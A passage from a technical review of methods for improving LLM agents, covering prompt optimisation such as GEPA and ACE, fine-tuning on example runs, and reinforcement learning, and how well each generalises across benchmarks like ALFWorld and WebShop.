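| LiveBench-Math: mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
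| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA's average score is 6 points higher than GRPO's, and it did better on every task except AIME. The widely quoted figure of "up to 35 times fewer runs" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs, while GRPO used 24,000. But a developer has to run the whole search, since they can't tell at run 678 whether a better prompt will follow. The complete searches took between 1,839 and 7,051 runs, which is 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO used.

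None of the six tasks is interactive in the way the kitchen and the terminal are. In HotpotQA and HoVer, the system searches in a fixed sequence of stages. The model writes the queries but does not choose its next action based on what it sees, so it cannot get stuck in a loop or recover from a bad move. The comparison therefore does not show which method is better for agents. GRPO also gained only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 runs, and a better-tuned version might have gained more.

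*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports that some GEPA searches fail to converge. It suggests that GEPA may fall behind reinforcement learning because GEPA makes a few large changes to the prompt, while reinforcement learning makes many small changes to the weights. Developers can also combine the two methods by training the prompt and the weights together.

### What the edits fix

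In an independent test reported in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to give only the final answer and to write exact values instead of decimals. The model's answers then matched the checker's format more often, and it responded 30% faster. The gain is useful, but there is little sign that the model became better at mathematics, and the result comes from a single search.

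A prompt edit can fix the failure it was written for and still make the agent worse overall. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), Qwen3-4B was shown one question it had answered wrongly and rewrote its own instructions. The new instructions fixed that question 52% of the time, compared with 27% for its other failures. But the overall score fell by an average of 19 points, and only 4 of the 27 rewritten prompts beat the original. In 58% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model ran out of space, used the wrong format or left out the final answer line, usually after rewriting the sentence that had controlled these things.

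When the harness added that sentence and the model could not edit it, the average loss shrank to a point or less. The second experiment also differed in other ways, but protecting the output format from edits is easy and seems wise.

Rewriting the prompt helped when it contained a real mistake. With wrong rules planted in the prompt, the 28 edits raised the score by an average of 5.4 points, and 21 of them beat the original. In a later experiment by He, Qwen3-4B's edits again helped only where the prompt contained a planted rule, by 2.2 to 4.4 points on new questions. GEPA ended at about the same average accuracy as a simple loop of eight edits.

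Even mistakes deliberately planted in the prompt can survive this process. One planted rule required counts to be written in words, so the model answered "five" where the checker required "5". In half of the 12 cases, the model wrongly concluded that it had failed to follow the rule. None of the 12 edits solved the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly. He also cites work by Melcer and colleagues in which prompt optimisation succeeded about as well with deliberately wrong feedback. A developer can therefore test whether the reflections matter by including a version with irrelevant ones, much as Che and colleagues did with their coin toss.

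One difficulty is that a failed run does not contain the right answer. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) therefore shows the model an earlier success on the same task next to the failure, so that it can compare the two instead of guessing. GEPA spends most of its runs on validation, so another variant, *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), saves computation by cutting full validations from 30 to 20. Its versions led in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

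### Notes that lose their detail

Having a model rewrite an agent's notes in full after each task can make them less useful. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 updates, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without notes.

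Their method, ACE, never rewrites the notes as a whole. It stores them as separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or harmed:

1. The agent attempts a task and marks which items were useful or misleading.
2. A second model call reads the run and extracts lessons.
3. A third turns the lessons into a few new or changed items.
4. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, merges these into the list. A separate step removes near-duplicates.

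One bad update can then damage only a few items. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, the average score rose from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA reached 46.4 with four times as many runs. The score averages the share of tasks completed and a stricter measure over groups of related tasks. A version with no separate call to extract lessons and only one pass through the practice tasks reached 55.1, so most of the gain came from the basic design.

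ACE also reached 57.2 without access to correct answers, because it could learn from whether its code ran or crashed. Without such feedback, the notes could do harm. In a task of labelling financial documents, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when the agent updated its notes as it went along without knowing whether its answers were right. Long notes are also unnecessary for some tasks, such as HotpotQA, where Zhang and colleagues say short general instructions often work better.

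### Learning from conversations

In a conversation, a user often reveals what they want bit by bit, and an agent may commit too early. Lin and colleagues tested this with an agent that writes database queries. Averaged over five models, it succeeded 74.3% of the time when it received the whole request at once and 33.3% when the request came in pieces.

In their method, one model comments on each turn of a conversation, predicting how the user will feel next and whether the conversation will succeed, and suggesting what to do differently. Another model then uses the comments to rewrite the agent's instructions. This raised the average to 40.8%, only slightly more than the 38.8% from comments on whole conversations. The average reached 47.7% when the rewriting model could also see all the earlier prompts and the comments on them, so most of the advantage came from this record of earlier mistakes.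 In a second test, with simulated users who booked hotels and trains, success rose from 42.0% to 61.9%.

The method worked less well when the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Medical experts preferred its answers on general medicine to those of HuatuoGPT-II, a model fine-tuned on medical data, in 86.7% of comparisons. Their preference was much weaker on traditional Chinese medicine. Lin and colleagues think this suggests that prompts cannot easily supply knowledge missing from a model's original training. HuatuoGPT-II could also be better at traditional Chinese medicine than at general medicine.

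### Models trained to write lessons

In all these methods, the model that writes the lessons has had no special training for it, but Shalev and colleagues (May 2026) trained one. Their lesson writer, Qwen2.5-7B, reads three or five runs by the agent, which is another copy of the same model, and writes a new prompt for the agent to use on tasks it has not seen. During training, the writer's reward is the agent's success when it repeats the earlier tasks with the new prompt.

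The researchers trained the writer on four of ALFWorld's task types and tested it on the other two. When the writer had three runs to read, the agent's success rate on cooling tasks was 13.3% with the starting prompt, 42.4% with prompts from the untrained writer and 49.2% with prompts from the trained one. On tasks with two objects, the rates were 27.7%, 34.6% and 42.5%. The gains over the starting prompt are somewhat inflated, because each writer's figure is the score of its best prompt out of ten, measured on the same tasks used to choose that prompt. Both writers had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fairer.

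One of the trained writer's lessons was to look for the fridge when the agent had to cool something, although no training task had involved cooling. This kind of lesson transfers to other kitchens, but this one was imprecise because it also recommended side tables.

Transfer to a different benchmark was inconsistent. The researchers trained two other writers on MiniHack, a set of small grid games, and tested them in ALFWorld. The writer given five runs at a time beat the untrained writer on four of six task types, but the one given three did worse on all six.

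In *RLPE*, published in October 2026, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read ten of another model's answers and then write a prompt. On logic puzzles of the kind it had trained on, its prompts led to 51.6% correct answers, compared with 44.8% for prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt-writing models ranked differently on JustLogic, a benchmark that none of them had trained on.

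| Source of the prompt | Correct on JustLogic (%) |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 48.4 |
| The 9B model before training | 50.0 |
| The 9B model after training on other puzzles | 53.0 to 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6 |
| GEPA | 65.5 |

GEPA could practise on JustLogic and choose its best prompt with a validation set, while the trained writers saw ten answers and wrote one prompt. So when feedback on the new task is available, using it to search for a prompt can work better than using a writer trained on other tasks. All of these puzzles require only a single answer, and Singhal and colleagues leave agents that act over many turns to future work.

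### How overfitting shows

A prompt that is overfitted to its practice tasks often looks like an improvement. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used GEPA to optimise the prompt of a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons named after individual tasks, and it contained details copied from those tasks. The agent's success rate on the 12 tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. When the researchers added ten new tasks, the optimised agent solved 54.5% of all 22 tasks, compared with 56.8% for the original agent.

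These figures imply 7 successes in 20 runs on the new tasks with the learned prompt, and 10 in 20 without it. A difference of three runs could easily be chance, so the text of the prompt is better evidence of overfitting than the scores. A developer can look for the same signs: task names, file names or literal answers in the prompt, and one new lesson for every failure. Deleting those lines and retesting on new tasks shows whether the lines helped.

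RELAI-VCL did best in this comparison, succeeding in 65% of runs on the new tasks. It rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve. But it could also change the agent's tools and code, which the version of GEPA tested could not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rejecting such changes. The researchers who ran the comparison work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL. Another study found that the benefit of a similar check varied between settings.

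### Moving a prompt to another model

A prompt developed with one model can be given to another and may keep some of its benefit. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the unchanged prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3 8B. Its average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About half of the 9.0-point gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose by 27.7 points, while scores on IFBench and both mathematics tests rose by only 1 to 3 points.

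The HotpotQA prompt explains why the second search should look for what the first one missed. This explanation is about the task, so it is equally useful to any model that writes the query. Advice that compensates for one model's habits is less likely to transfer to another. The test also covered only transfer from a weaker model to a stronger one, and a weaker model may not be able to follow a prompt written for a stronger one.

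In a different test, Singhal and colleagues had their trained writer, which had learned with GPT-OSS-20B, read each new model's answers and write new prompts for it. Average scores rose by 12.3 points for GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family, and by 1.2 points for GPT-5 nano. They fell by 1.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano and 3.4 for Gemma 4 26B. Even a prompt tailored to a model can therefore slightly lower its scores, so a developer who switches models should test the agent with the old prompt, a newly learned one and the plain starting prompt.

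## Fine-tuning the agent on example runs

Developers can use supervised fine-tuning to teach an agent something that a prompt cannot bring out. The agent is trained to imitate example runs, which is cheaper and more stable than reinforcement learning and needs no reward. But an agent can learn to reproduce the examples without learning why they worked, and it may then fail when the environment differs from the one in the examples.

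### The procedure

Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, prepared a search agent at the Chinese company Tencent in this way. The usual steps are:

1. A stronger model, the teacher, attempts each task several times.
2. A filter keeps the best run for each task. Li and colleagues let the teacher choose. If the environment has a checker, developers can keep only the successful runs.
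3. The developers mark which text the agent produced. The environment's replies stay in the input, but the loss leaves them out. This is called masking.
4. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss:

loss = −sum of ln p(token | instruction, history), over the agent's own tokens

In the kitchen run, "go to cabinet 1" counts towards the loss, but the environment's reply listing a bowl is masked out. If the model gives the three tokens of an action probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.02, and most of the correction goes to the second token. Masking matters because a web page can be far longer than the click that opened it. Without a mask, most of the training would teach the model to write web pages.

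Developers also have to decide whether to train the agent to write the final answer. Li and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B on both actions and answers, and another on actions alone, with a separate model to write the answers. On hard questions, a judge model rated the tool use as complete 46.4% of the time for the actions-only version, 40.4% for the version trained on both, and 35.3% for Qwen3-8B without this training.

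### States the examples never reach

An agent trained to imitate successful runs learns what to do in the situations those runs passed through. When it makes a mistake, it enters a situation the runs did not cover. For example, if an agent has a 3% chance of making such a mistake at each step and never recovers, it will make about nine of its choices in a 28-step run, on average, in situations its training did not cover.

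*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that the agent never sees what other actions would have done. An agent trained only on successful flight bookings has never seen the error message for an invalid date. Filtering can make this worse, because it removes many of the runs in which something went wrong and the teacher had to recover.

### Higher scores, but only in familiar environments

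In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 500 runs by GPT-4, which improved its score on HotpotQA by 77%. But a small set of runs is not always enough. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) used the same method with runs by ChatGPT. With 162 runs, the fine-tuned agent did worse on HotpotQA than a ReAct agent with six examples in its prompt, and with 512 it did about equally well.

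*AgentTuning* (2023) mixed runs from several environments with general instruction data so that the model would keep its other abilities. It reported good results on unseen agent tasks. *Agent-FLAN* (2024) refined the training data. It trained Llama 2 models on seven sources, including ALFWorld and WebShop, and kept others, such as SciWorld, for testing.

*AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) later trained Llama-3-8B on the Agent-FLAN data. The agent solved 67.2% of tasks in ALFWorld, which was in its training data, but only 1.1% in SciWorld. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model solved 7.8% there. In one SciWorld run, the agent was told that a fork was in the bedroom, but it searched the kitchen and looked for a drawer and a countertop, which exist in ALFWorld but not in SciWorld.

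### Does imitation memorise while reinforcement generalises?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that such failures come from the training method. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed a rule in each. The first is a card game in which the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The second is navigation through city streets, where the directions changed from compass points to "left", "right" and so on. The prompt stated the rules, so a model that followed them could have adapted.

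The table gives the results under the changed rules, in percent. The navigation figures are for single steps, not whole routes.

| Task | Before further training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning brought modest gains, especially in the card game. Most of the contrast comes from the damage done by imitation.

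#### The fixed-prompt explanation

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame the training prompts. If every example says that the moves are "up", "down", "left" and "right", the model can succeed in training without using that part of the prompt. They tested this in Sokoban with a "fake" environment, in which the prompt gives the moves new names but only the old names work. An agent should fail there if it follows the prompt and succeed if it ignores the new names.

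They then tried two changes to the examples. First, they gave the moves random names or varied the values of the face cards, and stated the names or values in each prompt. Second, they added written reasoning to the examples. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's success rates in percent.

| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Moves renamed with random symbols | Fake environment | Larger board, two boxes | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 |
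|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 93 | 19 | 23 | 6 |
| Varied prompts | 91 | 84 | 0 | 9 | 71 | 7 |
| Written reasoning | 100 | 22 | 3 | 28 | 90 | 86 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 93 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 55 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 80 |

The explanation fits the Sokoban results very well. The agent trained on answers alone solved 93% of puzzles in the fake environment and none when the new names were real. But on the card rule that Chu and colleagues tested, varied prompts raised the score only from 6% to 7%, while written reasoning raised it to 86%. Fixed prompts therefore explain only part of the original result.

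The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. In Sokoban, the model was rewarded for matching a move from a computed solution, not for solving the puzzle. Lin and colleagues also used the test results to choose the version of each model, picking the one with the best average. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning.

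#### The narrow-data explanation

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to the amount and source of training data as reasons imitation can generalize less well than reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitating one correct solution per problem did less well. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When imitation used about 39,000 correct solutions, the same number as in reinforcement learning, it scored nearly as high. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions made the scores equal, and replacing a tenth of this data with solutions from a larger model made imitation score higher.

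Some of these gains may reflect the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the untrained model scored 9.2%, the reinforcement-trained model 45.7% and one imitation-trained model 1.1%. The 1.1% score is far below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that the checker often failed to find an answer. MMLU-Pro alone accounts for about 3 points of the 10-point average gain from reinforcement learning.

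*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that when a model is trained to imitate long reasoning, its performance on other kinds of tasks first falls and later rises above its starting level. Testing the model partway through training can therefore make imitation look worse than it is. The paper also suggests that weaker models may copy the length and style of the reasoning without learning to reason.

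These replies show that imitation does not have to end in memorisation, but they do not show that it can replace reinforcement learning. The best examples in both experiments came largely from models already trained with reinforcement learning, and most of the tests involve single answers rather than runs in which the agent reacts to an environment. For agents, it is more useful to ask whether the training data contain varied instructions, mistakes and unexpected replies. Reinforcement learning produces at least the mistakes, since the agent learns from its own attempts, whereas with imitation someone has to add them to the data.

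### Adding errors and their corrections

Fu and colleagues built a training set, also called AgentRefine, in which the agent makes mistakes and corrects them:

1. GPT-4o receives a description of a person and invents an environment, a task and a set of actions that might suit them. It includes irrelevant places and objects to make mistakes likely.
2. In the style of a tabletop role-playing game, GPT-4o plays both the game master and the player. The game master points out wrong actions, and the player tries again.
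3. A program rejects runs with invalid actions, runs that end without success and runs with fewer than two corrections.
4. Training uses the loss above, but also masks the agent's wrong turns. The agent sees the mistake in its history and learns only the correction.

People agreed with 47 of 50 turns that GPT-4o had judged correct and 41 of 50 that it had judged wrong.

The researchers compared this data with Agent-FLAN and with AgentGym, a set of runs from many environments. The table shows the average percentage of each task that Llama-3-8B completed. An asterisk marks an environment that was in the training data. PDDL is a set of planning puzzles, and Jericho is a set of text adventure games.

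| Training | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SciWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction tuning | 46.1 | 56.5 | 41.1 | 38.4 | 24.3 |
| Agent-FLAN | 79.7* | 35.3 | 10.9 | 25.5 | 10.1 |
| AgentGym | 76.9* | 61.4* | 47.5* | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| AgentRefine | 63.8 | 50.4 | 42.6 | 37.8 | 32.3 |

AgentRefine did far better than the older data in environments new to the agent. But it clearly beat Meta's own version of the model only in ALFWorld and Jericho. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it did worse than Meta's version in all five environments. A developer who starts from a well-trained model should therefore check whether such data improve it.

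In a smaller experiment with 8,000 examples, the agent completed an average of 33.1% of each SciWorld task when the examples included corrections and 21.3% when they contained no mistakes. The average fell to 19.0% when the researchers removed the mask that kept the agent from learning the wrong turns. In ALFWorld, the corrections did not help (61.5% with them, 65.2% without), and learning the wrong turns lowered the result to 43.9%.

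This seems to conflict with Hou and colleagues' finding that incorrect solutions help. A likely reason for the difference is that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains many correct steps, whereas AgentRefine masks only the wrong turns.

### Adding the agent's own untried actions

AgentRefine's mistakes come from GPT-4o, and a smaller model may make different ones. Zhang and colleagues instead use the agent's own choices in a method they call early experience, which needs no reward. At each step of an expert's run, the agent proposes several other actions, and the researchers carry these out and record what happens.

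They use the results in two ways. In the first, the agent learns to predict the state that follows each action, much as in SPA, and then imitates the expert. In the second, the agent compares the results of its own action and the expert's, writes an explanation of why the expert's was better, and trains on the explanation together with the expert's action. For example, if the expert buys a blue shirt for $15 and the agent would have bought a red one for $30, the explanation is that the red shirt exceeds the $20 budget.

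These are some of the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

| Environment | Imitation only | With prediction | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| SciWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both versions beat plain imitation in all eight environments and with all three models tested. In WebShop, an eighth of the expert runs was enough to beat plain imitation of all of them. The explanations helped most in tasks with many constraints, such as planning a trip.

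Seeing what the alternative actions led to seems essential for the explanations. When the model had to justify the expert's actions without seeing these results, its WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. There was no similar check on the predictions, so some of the gain from prediction may have little to do with knowing what actions do, as in Che and colleagues' test with wrong observations.

The tests on unfamiliar tasks used new tasks or altered tools within the same environments, so they do not show that the method helps in an entirely new environment. The method teaches the agent where a wrong action leads but not what to do from there, so it supplies only part of what imitation leaves out. It also requires returning the environment to the same state before trying each alternative action, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible on a live website.

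### Four levels of change, and what each did

Lv and colleagues, in the study published in July 2026, compared imitation and reinforcement learning on multi-step use of tools. They gave Qwen2.5-7B twelve tools for looking up places in Beijing. To find a place from its phone number, for example, the agent first has to look up the name and then use the name to get the coordinates. The names and numbers were random, so the model could not know them beforehand. The researchers trained one agent on 6,050 examples of successful tool use and another by GRPO, then changed the environment at four levels:

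- perception, meaning how the request and the tools are worded;
- interaction, meaning what the tools return;
- reasoning, meaning the rules of the tools and the order in which they depend on each other;
- internalisation, meaning whether the agent can apply the same procedure in another field and recognise an impossible task.

The table gives percent accuracy on 880 test questions at the end of training. Where the researchers altered one tool at a time, the figure is an average over the altered tools.

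| Level | Change | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Perception | Request worded indirectly | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Perception | Request surrounded by irrelevant text | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Perception | Tool name replaced by a random code | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Perception | Familiar tool, but the description forbids its old use | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Interaction | Tool returns nothing | 55.2 | 62.5 |
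| Interaction | Reply tells the agent to use another tool | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Reasoning | Different discount rate for tickets | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Reasoning | Tools depend on each other in reverse order | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Internalisation | Medical registration instead of places | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The agent trained by reinforcement learning handled changed tools much better than the imitation agent, but changes to the request hurt it more. Irrelevant text lowered its score by 30 points, compared with 7 for the imitation agent. Neither agent could handle the reversed order. Both often acted as if the old order still applied, although the new order was in the tool descriptions.

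Both agents also tended to invent an answer when a necessary tool had failed and had no substitute. The imitation agent ignored the error. It refused to answer in only 0.2% of these cases, compared with 12.2% for the untrained model. The other agent usually acknowledged the error but made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues suggest that it learned to always answer because every task in its training had a solution.

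Imitation also made the model slower to switch tools when a reply named a replacement. On a scale where 1 means switching at once and values near 0 mean persisting with the old tool, the untrained model scored between 0.72 and 1.00, depending on the tool. The imitation agent scored between 0.12 and 0.32, and the reinforcement-trained agent scored at least 0.99. In the imitation agent's examples, every reply confirmed that the previous action had worked, so imitating them didn't require reading the replies closely. The reinforcement-trained agent had received error codes during training, so the two agents differed in their training data as well as their training method.

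### Adding deliberate disturbances

To repair the imitation agent, Lv and colleagues disturbed 30% of its training examples, a method they call Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning. Some of these examples contain an unexpected reply followed by the right response to it. Others contain a fatal error followed by a refusal, and others give the tools new names and descriptions. For each type of training disturbance, the first three columns of the table give the published change in accuracy relative to the undisturbed environment, and the last gives the percentage of impossible tasks that the agent refused.

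| Training examples | Old use of a tool forbidden | Reply names another tool | Reversed order | Impossible tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| With unexpected replies | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| With fatal errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| With rewritten tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| With all three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

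Each type mainly repaired the failure it resembled. For example, an agent that learned to respond to unexpected replies did not learn to refuse impossible tasks. Lv and colleagues generated the training disturbances without using the specific variations in the test, but the kinds of disturbance were largely the same in both. The results therefore show that imitation can prepare an agent for problems its developers foresee, but they provide little evidence about unforeseen problems.

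The gain on reversed order is also uncertain. The table lists the original loss as 28.0, but the detailed results show the same agent falling from 82.3% to 39.7%, a loss of 42.6 points.

### How to recognise memorisation

An agent that has memorised the examples can score as high in the training environment as one that understands its task. Three changes that leave the task the same can help tell the two apart.

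One test of a fine-tuned agent is to rename its actions. Fu and colleagues reworded ALFWorld's actions in five ways without changing their meaning. The Agent-FLAN agent's success rate fell from 67.2% to an average of 30.9%, and the AgentGym agent's fell from 61.9% to 31.2%. The AgentRefine agent, which had never trained in ALFWorld, rose from 44.8% to 49.3% and overtook both. These averages exclude the original wording, so the first two are lower than those in the paper, which include it. The test needs more than one new wording, because the Agent-FLAN agent's score ranged from 1.5% to 52.2% across the five. If an agent's score falls sharply, the fake environment designed by Lin and colleagues can show whether it is still using the old names.

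Reordering the list of tools adds no information, so a consistent fall in the score suggests that the agent has learned positions or a fixed block of text. Fu and colleagues show a case in which reordering the action descriptions was enough to disrupt the Agent-FLAN agent in ALFWorld.

**Changing the format of the observations**, so that the tools return the same facts as a sentence or a table instead of JSON, made almost no difference to either agent in the July 2026 study. But the change was mild. In the printed example, "location:" becomes "location is". An agent that passes such a test may still ignore the content of an observation, as the imitation agent did when a reply named another tool, so it helps to change the content of a reply too and check whether the agent's next action changes.

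Researchers should run the same tests on the untrained model, because some changes make a task harder for any model. When Lv and colleagues replaced tool names with random codes, the imitation agent lost 21% of its accuracy and the untrained model lost 24%, so the imitation agent's loss need not be a sign of memorisation.

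## Training the agent by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on its own attempts, including its mistakes, so the agent may cope better with a change of environment than one trained by imitation. Two 2026 studies trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. Scores in the other environments rose slightly on average in the study by Xi and colleagues, but mostly fell in the study by Liu and colleagues.

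### Large gains in training, small gains elsewhere

Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B separately in each of five environments, then tested each agent in all five. The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight runs of each task. An asterisk marks the environment each agent trained in.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
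|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5* | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1* | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9* | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0* | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8* |

The largest gain was 78.6 points, by the 3B model in ALFWorld after training there. In environments where the agents had not trained, the 3B model gained an average of 3.3 points and the 7B model 3.4.

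More than half of the 7B model's average gain comes from BabyAI, where every agent trained in other environments improved. Without BabyAI, the average gain is only 1.7 points. Training in other environments hardly improved performance on SearchQA and ALFWorld, which Xi and colleagues attribute to strict checks on actions and uninformative feedback, such as ALFWorld's "Nothing happens".

The results for WebShop vary most. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. The untrained model tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training in BabyAI cut the score from 28.6 to 10.3. *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, the version of the study for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, calls transfer to new environments "unstable", where the earlier version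 called it "weaker". "Unstable" is more accurate, since the changes range from −18 to +18 points. Some of the smaller changes may be chance, because each environment has only 90 to 400 test tasks and the published tables don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

Agents also make different types of errors in environments they weren't trained in. GPT-5 mini sorted the failed runs by type of error. In WebShop, contradictions and forgotten results made up 4.3% of errors for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere.

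Agents transferred much more reliably to harder tasks in the same environment. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the 7B model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. That order gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment, so it is a reasonable default but not always the best choice.

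### Did BabyAI's list of actions cause the drop?

Of the five environments, only BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues argue that the 7B model came to depend on this list and could no longer act properly in WebShop without it.

Their own results give several reasons to doubt this explanation. BabyAI training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. It also slightly improved the 7B model in TextCraft and ALFWorld, although neither environment supplies a list. When the 7B model trained in WebShop and then in BabyAI, its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.4. BabyAI training can do harm, as it cut the 3B model's ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5. But it harms different models in different environments, which a missing list does not explain.

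A small student project tested the explanation directly by training Qwen2.5-3B in BabyAI twice, once with the list at every step and once with only a few fixed examples of the action format. The two agents reached almost the same BabyAI score (32.1 and 32.3, up from 27.3), and neither improved in ALFWorld. Without the list at test time, the agent trained with it lost 4.8 points, while the untrained model lost 8.5, so training had, if anything, made the agent less dependent on the list. Adding a similar list to ALFWorld did not help either agent.

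The paper suggests that BabyAI instead teaches a habit of going straight to the nearest suitable object and acting on it. In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to heat an apple. It went to the fridge, found no apple, picked up a potato and spent the rest of the run trying to heat or cool it.

The project is good evidence against the list as a general cause, but it doesn't explain the 7B model's drop in WebShop. The project did not test WebShop, and it used the smaller model, which had improved in WebShop after BabyAI training in the original study. In ALFWorld, the untrained model solved only about one game in 80, so its score could barely fall. Training also raised the BabyAI score by only 5 points, compared with 25 for the same model in the original study, and each version was trained only once. A decisive test would be to train the 7B model with and without the list and compare the two agents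 in WebShop.

### Training in several environments

If one environment is too narrow, an obvious remedy is to train in more, but the agent may forget what it learned in the first environment when it trains in the second. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments.

Forgetting was mostly mild. Training in a second environment lowered the agent's score in the first by an average of 2.0 points. WebShop, SearchQA and BabyAI scores fell little or not at all, but TextCraft scores fell whichever environment came second, with the largest drop, from 80.9 to 71.6, after SearchQA. ALFWorld scores fell from 92.0 to 85.6 after BabyAI and to 87.8 after WebShop.

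In Xi and colleagues' detailed results, the agent trained in two stages did at least as well in the second environment as one trained only there in just five of the 20 pairs, and its average score was 2.3 points lower. The worst case was BabyAI after ALFWorld, with a score of 75.6 instead of 88.8. These results are less favorable than the paper's claim that two-stage training generally matches or exceeds ordinary training in the second environment. They suggest that training in one environment seldom helps an agent learn another, although the agent can learn the second without losing much of what it learned in the first.

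Forgetting can also lower an agent's scores in environments where it never trained. After ALFWorld training, the 7B model scored 72.9 in BabyAI. Further training in WebShop cut this to 49.7, below the untrained model's 67.0. A developer who retested only ALFWorld and WebShop would have missed this drop.

The order of training also matters, and the best order depends on the test environment. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, compared with 25.0 for the reverse order. Xi and colleagues attribute this to starting with the easier environment, BabyAI, which gives more feedback. In WebShop, however, the reverse order scored higher, at 44.4 compared with 33.7.

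Finally, they trained the agent in all five environments, either one after another or on a random mixture of tasks. Both approaches ended with similar scores, though the agent forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA in the long sequences. Training in all five left no new environment for testing, so the result shows that one agent can learn all five, but not that it would do better in a sixth.

### When scores in other environments fall

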